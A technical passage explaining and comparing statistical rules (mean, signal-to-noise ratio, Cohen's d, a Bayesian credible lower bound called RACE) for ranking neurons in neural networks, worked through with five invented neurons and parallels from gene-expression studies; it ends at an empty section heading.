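Wang and colleagues considered measuring every neuron against the direction of the final answer instead, as direct logit attribution does. They decided against it because that measure, too, doesn't account for what later layers do. They cite a four-layer model in which later components remove what earlier attention heads wrote, so an early product that points towards the answer may never reach the output. Measuring against the answer also favours late layers, whose outputs are already close to the form in which the model predicts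 words, over early layers that do preparatory work such as parsing. Measuring against the full residual stream would mix a module's work with everything written before it. So they keep the measure local and separately suppress the chosen neurons to test whether they affect the model's answers.

The choice of direction also matters when a module adds roughly the same large vector whatever the text, because the neurons that supply this vector will have high contributions everywhere. The signed contribution therefore has to be compared between inputs with and without a concept, as the average activation does.

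A neuron's net effect can also be small because large effects in opposite directions cancel. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) examines a small network that classifies images of digits. One neuron in its first layer is highly active on images of a 3 but contributes little to the score for "3", because its large positive and large negative effects along different routes through the later layers nearly cancel. These effects are similar in size to the neuron's effects on the score for "9", which add up to a strongly positive net effect.

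### The empirical mean

The simplest ranking rule that uses signed contributions is their plain average over all observations:

mⱼ = ( eⱼ(1) + eⱼ(2) + … + eⱼ(n) ) / n

Wang and colleagues call this average the empirical mean and use it as a baseline for their full method. Because the contributions at each observation sum to the length of the module's output, the empirical means of all the neurons sum to its average length. If that length were 50, neuron A's mean of 1.0 would be 2% of it. For the same reason, a token at which the module's output is ten times longer than usual has roughly ten times the influence on the scores.

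The rule ranks the five invented neurons C, A, D, B, E. B scores zero because its four contributions of 3 and four of −3 cancel. A neuron that contributes nothing would also score zero, so the empirical mean can't distinguish the two, and even the tiny D ranks above B.

One remedy is to average the positive and negative contributions separately. B then has a positive part of 1.5, which ties with C, and a negative part of −1.5. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* similarly separates positive from negative contributions in image classifiers before summing over the positions in an image.

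A neuron's activation can keep changing sign without producing B's pattern. Suppose a neuron pushes towards plural verb forms when its activation is positive and towards singular forms when it is negative. If the rest of the module pushes in the same direction as the neuron each time, the neuron's contributions are positive for both kinds of sentence. It could score as high as A, even with an average activation of zero. B's contributions change sign because its product sometimes pushes in the same direction as the module's total and sometimes against it. The contributions alone don't show whether the activation changes sign while the total keeps its direction, or the total changes direction while the activation keeps its sign.

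### Two readings of neuron E

E ranks last, with contributions between −1.8 and −2.2 at every observation. Such a neuron has two quite different interpretations.

E may be irrelevant to a researcher who wants to know which neurons supply the module's output, and can then be left out. Training adjusts the model's behaviour, not the direction of each product, so a module with thousands of neurons can easily contain some whose products oppose its total while others offset them. The main RACE score excludes such neurons by giving zero to every neuron whose estimated mean is negative.

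Or E may suppress something that would otherwise grow too strong. Gerstner and Schütze examined the weights of 12 models and found neurons that could do this. These neurons, which they call depletion neurons, detect a direction in the residual stream and write its opposite. They occur mostly in the last few layers. One of them, in the final layer of OLMo-7B, often lowers the prediction of "again" in contexts where the next word is "meanwhile" or "instead". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that depletion neurons sharpen the prediction by removing what the model doesn't need, but they have not yet tested this by switching the neurons off.

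However, depletion neurons can have positive contributions, because they oppose what is already in the residual stream, whereas E opposes its own module's output. Suppose earlier layers have made "again" too likely, and a late MLP corrects this with a total output that points away from "again". A neuron that suppresses "again" then agrees with the total and has a positive contribution. E, at the bottom of the list, would be a neuron that promotes "again".

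A researcher can choose between the readings by checking which words E's products make more or less likely, and then suppressing E to see what changes. In Qwen3-4B, suppressing the MLP neurons with the most reliably negative contributions lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points on one of two code benchmarks and did not lower it on the other.

Until such a test is done, sorting by the absolute value of the mean and listing its sign separately allows for both possibilities. This gives the order E, C, A, D, B. B drops to last because its positive and negative contributions cancel in the mean, before the absolute value is taken.

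## What does a signal-to-noise ratio reward?

The empirical mean ranks neuron C above the steadier neuron A, although C's whole score comes from one observation. If that observation were 8 instead of 12, both neurons would have a mean of 1.0 and would tie. A signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) would still distinguish them because it divides the mean by the standard deviation.

Wang and colleagues use such a ratio as a baseline in RACE:

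SNRⱼ = max(0, mⱼ) / (sⱼ + ε)

Here mⱼ is the mean of the neuron's signed contributions, sⱼ is their standard deviation, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The maximum gives a score of zero to every neuron with a negative mean. For the five invented neurons, with ε left out, the results are:

| Neuron | Mean | Standard deviation | SNR | t-statistic | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
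| A | 1.0 | 0.16 | 6.2 | 17.6 | 0.026 |
| B | 0 | 3.21 | 0 | 0 | 10.3 |
| C | 1.5 | 4.24 | 0.35 | 1.0 | 18 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.00076 | 13.2 | 37.4 | 0.0000006 |
| E | −2.0 | 0.16 | 0 | −35.3 | 0.026 |

The SNR order is D, A, C, with B and E tied at zero. Without the maximum, E would score −12.5, so a ranking by absolute value would put E second.

C's low score doesn't depend on the size of its one large value, because doubling that value doubles both the mean and the standard deviation. A neuron that is zero at all but one of n observations has an SNR of 1/√n, here 0.35. Now suppose a neuron contributes the same positive amount at a fraction p of the observations and nothing at the rest. For large n, its SNR is √(p/(1 − p)), which depends only on how often the neuron contributes. The SNR is 0.1 if p is 1%, 1 if p is one half and 3 if p is 90%.

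### SNR and the t-statistic

The t-statistic divides the mean by its standard error instead of its standard deviation:

tⱼ = mⱼ / (sⱼ/√n) = √n × mⱼ/sⱼ

Every neuron in a recording has the same number of observations, n. Multiplying all the ratios by √n doesn't change their order, so SNR and t rank the neurons the same way, apart from the effects of ε and the maximum. With eight observations, √n is 2.83, which turns A's 6.2 into 17.6 and D's 13.2 into 37.4.

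The two scores differ once a researcher applies a cut-off. A neuron whose standard deviation is 100 times its mean has an SNR of 0.01. Its t-statistic would be 3.1 on the 98,560 observations from MBPP+ and 8.4 on the 705,426 from MATH-500, both above the usual threshold of about 2. A cut-off on t therefore accepts more neurons as the recording gets longer, even though none of them has become steadier. A large t shows that a neuron's true mean is probably not zero, but it doesn't show that the neuron contributes reliably.

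The formula also assumes independent observations, which tokens from the same answer may not be. If two neurons have an SNR of 0.2 on MBPP+, the formula gives both a t-statistic of 63. That is correct for a neuron that varies independently from token to token. But a neuron that keeps one value throughout each of the 378 answers has only 378 independent values, so its t-statistic should be 3.9. Correcting for this dependence, for example by averaging each answer first, can therefore rank neurons differently from the SNR.

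### Comparing two groups of inputs

A high SNR on Python code doesn't show that a neuron has anything to do with Python, for the same reason that a high average doesn't. The two-group version of the ratio is Cohen's d:

d = (mean in group 1 − mean in group 2) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of the two within-group variances, weighted by their degrees of freedom. If the groups have n₁ and n₂ observations, the ordinary two-sample t-statistic is d / √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), so d and t again rank neurons in the same order. If a neuron is silent in one of two equally large groups, its d is √2 times its SNR in the other group.

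The denominator of d contains only the spread within the groups, so a neuron can rank very differently by d than by SNR. If B is positive on plural subjects and negative on singular ones, as in the earlier example, its SNR is zero, but its d is infinite because it doesn't vary within either group.

Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, use d to find neurons that respond to harmful requests. They treat each output of the gate weights and each output of the up weights as a separate neuron, and select neurons by two tests:

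- The mean-difference test subtracts a neuron's mean on harmless requests from its mean on harmful ones. The neuron passes if its difference is more than two standard deviations above the layer's average difference. This standard deviation describes how the differences vary between neurons, not how one neuron varies between inputs.
- The effect-size test requires a d above 1.0.

Liang and colleagues add the second test because a neuron can have a large mean difference after responding strongly to a single harmful request. In their main text they describe the selected neurons as passing both tests, but in the appendix they keep every neuron that passes either one, which leaves the problem in place. If C's eight values came from harmful requests and it were silent on eight harmless ones, its d would be only 0.5, but it could still be selected for its mean difference. Under the same conditions,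 D would have a d of 18.7 and be selected by the other test. Requiring both tests would guard better against both kinds of neuron.

The effect-size test also keeps only positive values of d. This restriction is meaningful for the gate part, but the sign of the up part is arbitrary, by the flipping argument in the previous section. An up output that falls sharply on harmful requests is just as informative as one that rises, and a cut-off on the absolute value of d would select both. Amplifying the neurons selected for English did reduce harmful answers in several languages, but this result is for the combined set and does not show what the test on d contributed.

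Enkhbayar (2025), in *Atomic Literary Styling*, applies the same score to prose style in GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. Enkhbayar compares 156 chunks of Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* with 153 chunks of imitations written by GPT-4, each 512 tokens long. Enkhbayar averages each neuron's activation over each chunk, ranks the neurons by the absolute value of d, and tests each difference with Welch's t, a t-statistic that allows the two groups to have different variances.

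If none of the model's 98,304 MLP neurons distinguished the texts, about 4,900 would still pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05 by chance. The Bonferroni correction limits these false positives by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. Enkhbayar starts from 0.001, which gives a corrected threshold of about 10⁻⁸. By a rough calculation, a neuron needs an absolute d of about 0.67 to pass the corrected threshold at this sample size, compared with 0.22 for p < 0.05.

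However, the study's main count, 27,122 significant neurons out of 32,768 in the last eight layers, uses p < 0.05 without the correction. The reported effect sizes also conflict, with a maximum of 1.4 and an average of about 0.1 in the text but 3.12 and 0.45 in a table. If the count is right, the average of 0.1 must be wrong, because 83% of the neurons would have an absolute d above 0.22, which would already make the average at least 0.18. The count of 156 chunks is suspicious too, because a story of 14,000 words has perhaps 19,000 tokens, enough for about 50 chunks with the stated overlap of 128 tokens. To get 156, neighbouring chunks would have to share about three quarters of their text, which would make the t-statistics too large.

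Enkhbayar then set highly ranked neurons to zero and scored the generated prose by its short words, sentence length and commas. Removing ten neurons one at a time worsened the score in four cases but improved it by 8.8% on average. In layer 21, removing one neuron lowered the score by 13.4%, removing two hardly changed it, and removing 50 raised it by 25.7%, from 0.793 to 0.997. Removing neurons from four layers together lowered the score by 20.7%.

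Enkhbayar concludes that a neuron can respond to literary text without helping to produce it. This is true in general, but these results are weak evidence for it. The study generates only 250 tokens from each of three prompts and doesn't include a comparison with random neurons. The score also rises and falls erratically as neurons are added, so it may mostly reflect chance. Enkhbayar acknowledges that such a simple score may not capture literary quality.

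d also depends on whether one observation is a single token or a chunk average. If the 512 tokens in a chunk were independent, averaging them would leave the difference between the means unchanged but divide the standard deviation by about 23, making d about 23 times larger. Real tokens are not independent, so the effect is smaller, but a d of 1.0 between chunk averages is still a weaker separation than a d of 1.0 between single tokens. The same holds for SNR, so a cut-off from one study cannot simply be applied to another.

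Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, combines d with three other scores to find emotion-related neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision–language model. The neurons are MLP channels, recorded at the last token of the prompt, and the search uses 211 images for each of four classes: fear, happiness, sadness and neutral. For fear, the scores are:

- Cohen's d between fear images and neutral ones.
- The mean on fear images minus the mean on all images, divided by the standard deviation over all images.
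- How often the neuron is among the top 1% of its layer on fear images, minus the average of this frequency for the other classes.
- How well the neuron's distribution of values identifies the class, with a positive sign if it points towards fear.

The top lists hardly overlap. The number of neurons two lists share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, was between 0.000 and 0.030. For two lists of 256 neurons, 0.030 means about 15 in common.

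Even the two scores based on means can disagree a lot. Suppose one neuron rises by three within-class standard deviations on fear images only, and another rises by the same amount on all three emotions. Both have a d of 3 against neutral images. The second score is 1.37 for the fear-only neuron and 0.46 for the other, because the other emotions raise the latter's overall mean. The second score is better here for finding neurons specific to fear, while d is better for finding neurons that respond to emotion in general.

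Zhou averages a neuron's ranks on the four lists and gives it the worst possible rank on any list where it isn't a candidate. The frequency score gives some protection against neurons like D, which would never be among the most active in their layer. Setting the 256 combined fear neurons to zero lowered the model's recognition rate for fear images by 12.9 percentage points, or about 9 of 70 test images, and left the other emotions almost unchanged. Zeroing control sets of the same size had almost no effect. The combined list evidently contains neurons that matter for this task, but the experiment doesn't separate d's contribution from that of the other three scores.

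### The tiny neuron at the top of the list

D ranks first by SNR although it contributes 100 times less than A. Multiplying all of a neuron's contributions by a positive number multiplies the mean and the standard deviation equally, so their ratio doesn't change. D ranks above A because its standard deviation is 7.6% of its mean, compared with 16% for A.

An advantage of cancelling scale is that the rescaling trick, which can move a neuron anywhere in a ranking by average activation, doesn't change the SNR of its activations as long as the multiplier is positive. But the ratio also cancels real differences in size. If someone made a neuron's output vector 1,000 times shorter and changed nothing else, the neuron would have almost no effect on the model, yet its activations would have the same SNR.

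Cohen's d has the same weakness. With the same plural and singular labels, D's means are 0.0095 and 0.0105, a difference of 0.001. D still has an absolute d of 1.73, compared with 0.71 for C, whose means differ by 3.

Wang and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in Qwen3-4B, where suppressing the MLP neurons with the highest SNR hardly affected coding. They suggest that the ratio ranks weak fluctuations too highly when the measured variance is small. One way to check would be to compare the mean contributions of the neurons selected by SNR with those of neurons selected by the plain mean.

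Very small spreads are also hard to measure. Zhou's model calculates activations in bfloat16, a number format in which neighbouring values differ by roughly 0.4% to 0.8%. If a neuron's activation varies by less than that, every recorded value may be the same, making the standard deviation zero. Zhou calculates the statistics more precisely, updating a running mean and a running sum of squared deviations for each neuron. The common shortcut, subtracting the squared mean from the mean of the squares, loses accuracy when the spread is small compared with the mean, as it is for the neurons that SNR ranks highest.

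Statisticians met the same problem in gene-expression studies, which compare thousands of genes using only a few samples each. Some genes have tiny measured variances and therefore very large t-statistics. In *Significance Analysis of Microarrays Applied to the Ionizing Radiation Response*, Tusher, Tibshirani and Chu (2001) add a positive constant s₀ to the denominator of every gene's t-statistic. They choose s₀ from the data so that scores are no more spread out among genes with small denominators than among other genes.

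Adding a constant to the standard deviations of the invented neurons changes their order as follows:

| Constant added | A | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 6.24 | 0.354 | 13.21 | D, A, C |
| 0.01 | 5.87 | 0.353 | 0.93 | A, D, C |
| 0.1 | 3.84 | 0.345 | 0.099 | A, C, D |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.286 | 0.010 | A, C, D |
| 10 | 0.098 | 0.105 | 0.001 | C, A, D |

If the ε in an SNR formula is the size of a typical rounding guard, such as 0.000001, it has almost no effect here, because D's standard deviation is more than 700 times larger. It moves D down the ranking only if it is comparable to the spread of ordinary neurons. If ε is very large, differences in spread no longer matter and neurons are ranked by their mean. The right size also varies between layers, because contributions in RACE tend to grow with depth. A single ε for the whole model would penalise small spreads heavily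 in early layers and hardly at all in late ones.

Smyth (2004), in *Linear Models and Empirical Bayes Methods for Assessing Differential Expression in Microarray Experiments*, instead pulls each gene's variance towards a typical value:

adjusted variance = (d₀s₀² + ks²) / (d₀ + k)

Here s² is the gene's own variance, k is its degrees of freedom (n − 1 for a single group), s₀² is the typical variance, and d₀ sets how much weight it receives. Smyth estimates s₀² and d₀ from all the genes together. With illustrative values of d₀ = 1 and s₀² = 0.026, the median of the five neurons' variances, and with eight observations, D's score drops from 13.2 to 0.18, A's stays at 6.2 and C's becomes 0.38, so the order is now A, C, D.

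But this remedy weakens as the number of observations grows. With 98,560 observations and the same settings, D would score 11.0 and rank first again. Smyth's method corrects variances that look small by chance in a small sample, but D's true variance is small. Neuron recordings usually have many observations, so a constant based on the typical spread in the layer suits them better, because its size doesn't depend on the recording's length. RACE's main score subtracts a margin of uncertainty from the mean instead of using a ratio.

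A simpler option is to set separate minimums for the mean and the SNR. Requiring a mean of at least 0.5 and an SNR of at least 1 would leave only A.

### When variation is useful

SNR treats variation as a fault, but some researchers select neurons because they vary. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, study which visual properties activate neurons in image classifiers. For them, a neuron is one channel of a convolutional layer, averaged over the positions in an image patch. They choose neurons in three steps:

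1. Discard the quarter of each layer's neurons with the lowest variance.
2. Of the rest, keep the 100 whose activations correlate most strongly with the classifier's confidence, in either direction.
3. Of those, keep the 50 with the highest variance.

In the deepest layer they examine in ResNet50V2, this reduces 2,048 neurons to 50.

Their method needs a neuron's activation to vary. It looks for a property that separates images on which the neuron reaches at least 80% of its maximum activation from images on which its activation is above zero but at most 20% of that maximum. A's activation ranges from 0.8 to 1.2, so it would have no images in the second group and nothing to compare. Ranking the invented neurons by variance gives the order C, B, then A and E tied, then D, so the neuron with the highest SNR comes last.

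Dalal and colleagues used held-out images to test the properties they had found, and 27.4% of 48,013 pairs of a neuron and a type of property passed. The test covered only neurons kept by the variance filter, so it doesn't show whether the discarded ones would have done worse. Variance also depends on scale more than the average activation does, because rescaling a gated neuron by c multiplies its variance by c².

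What counts as noise in a language model's activations depends on what the researcher knows about the inputs. Measuring the same gene-expression sample twice gives different readings, but a model given the same text twice computes the same activations, apart from rounding. Its "noise" is therefore variation from the input that the researcher hasn't explained.

We can measure how much of a neuron's variation the input labels explain by splitting its sum of squared deviations into a part between groups of inputs and a part within them. With the plural and singular labels, all of B's total of 72 lies between the groups. The share is 3% for A and 14% for C, and 14% is what random labels would produce on average with eight observations. B's variation therefore signals grammatical number, although B still opposes its module's output half the time.

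Some of the spread in signed contributions comes from the rest of the module. If the length of the module's output averages 50 with a standard deviation of 25, a neuron that supplies exactly 2% of it every time has a mean of 1.0, a standard deviation of 0.5 and an SNR of 2. Neuron A has the same mean but an SNR of 6.2. Dividing each contribution by the length of the output before calculating the SNR would remove this source of spread, and the neuron with the constant share would then rank first.

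Unexplained variation may also be a response that nobody has labelled yet. If C's value of 12 came from a rare phrase, a researcher could collect more texts containing the phrase and record C only where it occurs. If those values were all close to 12, C's SNR would be very high on the phrase but still low on ordinary text.

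## How does ranking by a Bayesian lower bound work?

D ranks first by signal-to-noise ratio because its mean is tiny but its standard deviation is even smaller. RACE's main score, which Wang and colleagues call Conservative Alignment Magnitude (CAM), instead subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each neuron's estimated mean contribution. The result is a credible lower bound, which the neuron's true mean exceeds with 95% probability under their statistical model.

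The true mean is the neuron's average contribution over all inputs of the relevant kind, such as all Python problems. A recording covers only a sample of those inputs, so its average can be higher or lower than the true mean.

### The model of a single neuron

The model treats a neuron's contributions as independent draws from a normal distribution (the bell curve) whose mean μ and variance σ² are unknown. The calculation handles each neuron separately.

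Neurons A and E fit a bell curve reasonably well. B takes only the values 3 and −3, and C has seven zeros and a 12, so neither fits. Wang and colleagues call the normal distribution a working model. With many independent observations, the shape of the data matters little, because averages of many values are roughly normal. In a short recording, the normal model can mislead. Suppose a neuron contributes 1 at 99% of observations and −100 at the other 1%. Its true mean is −0.01, but eight observations have a 92% chance of missing the rare value, and eight 1s would give the neuron a RACE score of 0.56.

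The assumption of independence also fails for tokens from the same answer, which makes the margin too small.

### The prior in plain words

A Bayesian calculation needs a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of μ and σ² before anyone looks at the data. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior, the probabilities afterwards. RACE uses a Normal-Inverse-Gamma prior. Its inverse-gamma part is a distribution over positive numbers and describes the variance. Its normal part describes the mean once the variance is known, as a bell curve with variance σ²/λ₀ around a central guess. Four numbers fix the whole prior:

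| Number | Default | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| μ₀ | 0 | The central guess for the mean |
| λ₀ | 1 | The weight of that guess, counted in observations |
| α₀ | 1 | The weight of the guess about the variance, equal to 2α₀ = 2 observations |
| β₀ | 1 | The size of the guessed variance, roughly β₀/α₀ = 1 |

With these defaults, half the prior probability lies on variances above 1.44. A's measured variance is 0.026, and the prior probability of a neuron at least that steady is about 10⁻¹⁷.

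This prior is practical because it is conjugate to the normal model, so the posterior has the same form with four updated parameters. Computing them takes only a little arithmetic per neuron.

### The four updates

Let m be the plain average of a neuron's n contributions, and SS the sum of their squared deviations from m. The updates are:

1. λₙ = λ₀ + n
2. αₙ = α₀ + n/2
3. μₙ = (λ₀μ₀ + nm) / λₙ
4. βₙ = β₀ + SS/2 + λ₀n(m − μ₀)² / (2λₙ)

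λₙ and αₙ depend only on the number of observations, so they are the same for every neuron. For the invented neurons, λₙ is 9 and αₙ is 5.

The third gives the posterior mean, a weighted average of the prior guess and the recorded average. Statisticians call this pull towards the prior guess shrinkage. With the defaults, the posterior mean is nm/(n + 1), which shrinks every neuron's mean by one ninth, so A's falls from 1.0 to 0.889. Shrinkage alone therefore leaves the order unchanged, and Wang and colleagues point out that their posterior mean is a rescaled empirical mean.

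The fourth update determines how uncertain the mean is. For A, it gives

βₙ = 1 + 0.09 + 0.444 = 1.534

The 1 is β₀, the 0.09 is half of A's SS of 0.18, and the 0.444 comes from the distance between A's average and the prior guess of zero. Only the 0.09 reflects A's own variation, and it makes up just 6% of the total.

Setting μ₀ = 0 and λ₀ = 1 has the same effect as adding one invented observation of zero to the recording. A's eight values and a zero have a mean of 0.889 and a sum of squared deviations of 1.069, which is twice the sum 0.09 + 0.444 in the formula.

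### From the posterior to a score

The ranking needs a distribution for μ alone. Averaging over all possible values of σ² gives a Student's t distribution, which looks like a bell curve with heavier tails. It is centred on μₙ, has 2αₙ degrees of freedom (10 in the example), and has the scale

scale = √( βₙ / (αₙλₙ) )

This scale plays the part that the standard error plays in ordinary statistics. The score is

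score = max(0, μₙ − t × scale)

where t is the number that a standard t-distributed quantity stays below with probability 1 − γ. The default γ is 0.05, which makes t 1.812 at 10 degrees of freedom. For A:

1. The scale is √(1.534 / 45) = 0.185.
2. The margin is 1.812 × 0.185 = 0.335.
3. The score is 0.889 − 0.335 = 0.55.

The published formula also multiplies the result by an indicator that is zero unless μₙ is positive. The indicator has no effect when γ is below one half, because subtracting a positive margin from a negative mean already gives a negative number.

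The same steps give the results for all five neurons, calculated here from the published formulas:

| Neuron | Posterior mean | Scale | Mean minus margin | Probability that the true mean is positive | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.889 | 0.185 | 0.55 | over 99.9% | 0.55 |
| B | 0 | 0.907 | −1.64 | 50% | 0 |
| C | 1.333 | 1.202 | −0.85 | 85% | 0 |
| D | 0.0089 | 0.149 | −0.26 | 52% | 0 |
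| E | −1.778 | 0.252 | −2.24 | under 0.1% | 0 |

C has the largest posterior mean, but its single 12 also produces an SS of 126, and the resulting margin of 2.18 is larger than the mean. Under the model, C's true mean is probably positive, but the probability is below the required 95%. B's mean is zero, so any margin makes its lower bound negative. E is as steady as A but has a negative mean.

D also scores zero, but because of the prior. Although its eight contributions are all positive and hardly vary, nearly all of its βₙ of 1.00005 comes from the prior. This leads to a margin of 0.27, about 30 times D's posterior mean. The posterior probability that D's true mean is positive is only 52%.

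A neuron's score is positive only if its posterior mean divided by its scale exceeds t. This ratio therefore determines which neurons are listed, and those neurons are then ranked by score.

The choice of γ sets how strict the first step is. At γ = 0.5, t is zero and the neurons with positive means keep the order of the plain mean. At γ = 0.001, t is 4.14 and A's score falls to 0.12. Wang and colleagues report that, with ten prompts, lowering γ from 0.05 to 0.001 reduced the share of neurons with positive scores from 81.75% to 62.24% without displacing the most prominent ones.

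### The mirror image for negative neurons

A second score does the same for neurons that oppose their module's output:

negative score = max(0, −μₙ − t × scale)

E's negative score is 1.778 − 1.812 × 0.252 = 1.32, and the other four score zero. E gets more than twice A's 0.55 because its mean is twice as far from zero. E and A have the same spread, but E has the larger scale because the fourth update counts the distance from the prior guess as uncertainty. Without that term, E's negative score would be 1.50.

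Wang and colleagues use the negative score only for comparison. Someone looking for strong, steady neurons of either sign could sort by the larger of the two scores, which puts E first and A second.

### Why a steady but tiny neuron cannot win

A neuron that contributed exactly 0.01 at every observation would have a standard deviation of zero and an enormous signal-to-noise ratio.

In RACE, βₙ can never fall below β₀. With the default settings, the scale therefore cannot fall below

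√( 1 / ((1 + n/2)(1 + n)) )

however little the contributions vary. For eight observations this minimum is 0.149, almost exactly D's scale. A neuron with perfectly constant contributions then needs a mean above 0.31 to get a positive score. Wang and colleagues derive the minimum to explain why their score avoids the problem of the ratio when data are scarce. It falls roughly in proportion to the number of observations.

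### A prior value of 1 has units

Whether a mean of 0.31 is large or small depends on the module. β₀ is measured in squared contributions, so a value of 1 is a stronger prior when contributions are small than when they are large. The other prior settings don't depend on the scale of the contributions, because λ₀ and α₀ are counts and a μ₀ of zero is the same at any scale.

Multiplying every contribution in the example by the same number shows the effect:

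| Multiplier | A's score | D's score | E's negative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 6.90 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 100 | 69.1 | 0.56 | 140.9 |

If β₀ were zero, scaling all contributions would scale the scores by the same factor. Because β₀ isn't zero, A's score drops to zero when all contributions are ten times smaller, even though its size and steadiness relative to the other neurons haven't changed. Contributions in RACE tend to grow with depth, so the same prior is stricter in early layers than in late ones. Ranking within each layer avoids comparing neurons across layers, but the prior is still stricter in the early layers.

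Wang and colleagues tested values of λ₀ and β₀ from 0.001 to 1,000 and of α₀ from 0.5 to 50. The top 1% of neurons barely changed. When two lists were compared, the number of neurons on both, divided by the number on either, was at least 0.98. That robustness depends on having many observations. With eight observations, setting β₀ to 100 makes every score in the example zero, including E's, which was negative.

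The prior could instead adapt to each layer, in the way that Smyth's method adapts to the genes in a study. RACE's scale can be written in nearly the same form as Smyth's adjusted variance:

scale² = v / (n + 1), where v = (2 × 1 + SS + nm²/(n + 1)) / (n + 2)

Here the typical variance is fixed at 1 and its weight at 2. The main difference in form is the last term in the numerator, which comes from guessing that the mean is zero. Estimating β₀ separately for each layer would make the ranking independent of the units in which activations are measured.

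### The same rule without the prior

Very little of this calculation depends on being Bayesian. A flat prior, which favours no particular mean, corresponds to λ₀ = 0, α₀ = −1/2 and β₀ = 0. The updates then simplify:

1. λₙ = n and αₙ = (n − 1)/2.
2. μₙ = m, so the mean does not shrink.
3. βₙ = SS/2.
4. The scale is √(SS / (n(n − 1))) = s/√n, where s is the standard deviation.

The scale is now the ordinary standard error, and mean minus margin becomes

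m − t × s/√n

with n − 1 degrees of freedom. This is the one-sided 95% confidence limit found in introductory statistics textbooks. Its textbook interpretation is different: under the same normal model, limits calculated this way lie below the true mean in 95% of repeated samples. The number itself is the same.

For eight observations, t is 1.895, and the lower limits are 0.89 for A, 0.0095 for D, −1.34 for C, −2.11 for E and −2.15 for B. A ranks first even without a prior. D ranks second because its limit is only slightly below its mean, but A's limit is 94 times D's. A lower limit cannot exceed the mean, so a neuron with a mean of 0.010 cannot rank above one with a limit of 0.89, however little its activation varies.

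The signal-to-noise ratio and the RACE score therefore differ in three respects. One divides the mean by a measure of spread, while the other subtracts a margin from it. One uses the standard deviation, while the other uses something close to the standard error. And only the RACE score has a prior. The table separates the first and last of these differences, using the standard error or its Bayesian counterpart throughout and leaving out the cut at zero:

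| Rule | No prior | RACE's default prior |
|---|---|---|
| Divide | D 37.4, A 17.6, C 1.0, B 0, E −35.3 | A 4.8, C 1.1, D 0.06, B 0, E −7.0 |
| Subtract | A 0.89, D 0.0095, C −1.34, E −2.11, B −2.15 | A 0.55, D −0.26, C −0.85, B −1.64, E −2.24 |

Either change alone moves A ahead of D. Switching from the standard deviation to the standard error does not, because it multiplies every ratio by the same √n and leaves their order unchanged. With subtraction, the choice does affect the order. Subtracting 1.895 standard deviations instead of standard errors would leave A at 0.70 and D at 0.0086, but C would drop to −6.54, behind B and E.

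RACE's experiments cannot show which difference is responsible for its results. Wang and colleagues compare their score with the plain mean, the signal-to-noise ratio and the negative score, but not with the ordinary confidence limit. They describe the signal-to-noise ratio as replacing the Bayesian penalty with a frequentist one, but it also divides instead of subtracting and uses a standard deviation instead of a standard error.

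Subtraction is a more likely explanation than the prior for why their score did better than the ratio on MLP neurons in the code recording. They suggest that the ratio ranks weak fluctuations too highly, and that the prior's margin protects their score from this. But with the recording's 98,560 observations, the smallest possible scale is only about 0.000014. In a layer whose output has a length of 50, the average contribution of 9,728 neurons would be about 0.005, more than 200 times the corresponding margin.

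### Lower limits in gene rankings

Geneticists have used lower limits in this way for some time. *Topconfects* (Harrison, Pattison and colleagues, 2019) ranks genes by how strongly their activity differs between two groups of samples, such as tumours and healthy tissue. It measures the difference as a log₂ fold change, where 1 means a doubling and −1 a halving.

Harrison and colleagues start with a statistical test of whether a gene's true change, in either direction, is larger than some amount e. They then find the largest e that the test still supports. For a gene with an estimated change of 5, a standard error of 1 and 10 degrees of freedom, the largest e is about 5 − 1.81 = 3.19 at the 5% level. The full method also corrects for testing thousands of genes by requiring stronger evidence for the large values at the top of the list than for those further down. They call the result a confident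 effect size, and mention credible bounds as its Bayesian counterpart.

Two simulations compared several ways of ranking 15,000 simulated genes whose correct order was known. Each group had between 2 and 128 samples, and each method was scored by how many of the true top 20, 100 and 500 genes it found. Ranking by the estimated change did worst when the variance differed widely between genes, because some highly variable genes had large estimates by chance. It did well when the variances were more alike. Ranking by p-value did poorly in both simulations.

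Ranking genes by the end of a 95% confidence interval, without correcting for the number of genes, did about as well as the full method. It did worse only when variances differed greatly and samples were few. This is the closest available evidence on the comparison missing from RACE, and it favours the simple limit. However, the genes had at most 128 samples per group, so the result may not apply to neurons with 98,560 observations.

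The uncorrected limit is less reliable as proof that any particular effect is real. If all 9,728 neurons in a layer had a true mean of zero, about 5% of them, or 486, would still have a positive 95% confidence limit. Harrison and colleagues also found that uncorrected limits did not control the rate of false discoveries. A credible bound avoids this problem only if its prior matches the distribution of true means across neurons, but RACE fixes its prior in advance. Its scores can still put neurons in a useful order, but a positive score does not establish that a neuron's true mean is positive.

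In real data, the choice of rule changed which biological processes ranked highly. In 97 pairs of tumour and normal samples from breast cancer patients, 13,784 of 17,932 genes passed an ordinary significance test, far too many to follow up. Ranking by p-value favoured genes involved in cell division, whose changes were often smaller but very consistent. Ranking by confident effect size favoured genes involved in communication between cells and the growth of blood vessels, whose changes were larger on average but varied more from patient to patient. When Harrison and colleagues kept only ten patients, one gene moved from 45th place to 3rd, so chance can still affect a ranking by lower limit when the sample is small.

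A ranking can also combine dividing and subtracting. *A time-resolved meta-analysis of consensus gene expression profiles during human T-cell activation* first divides each gene's change by its standard deviation, then ranks the genes by a lower limit on the combined result. For neurons, the equivalent would be a lower limit on the signal-to-noise ratio. Ranking by this limit would put D above A again, because with equal numbers of observations the neuron with the larger ratio also has the larger limit.

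### What a lower limit optimises

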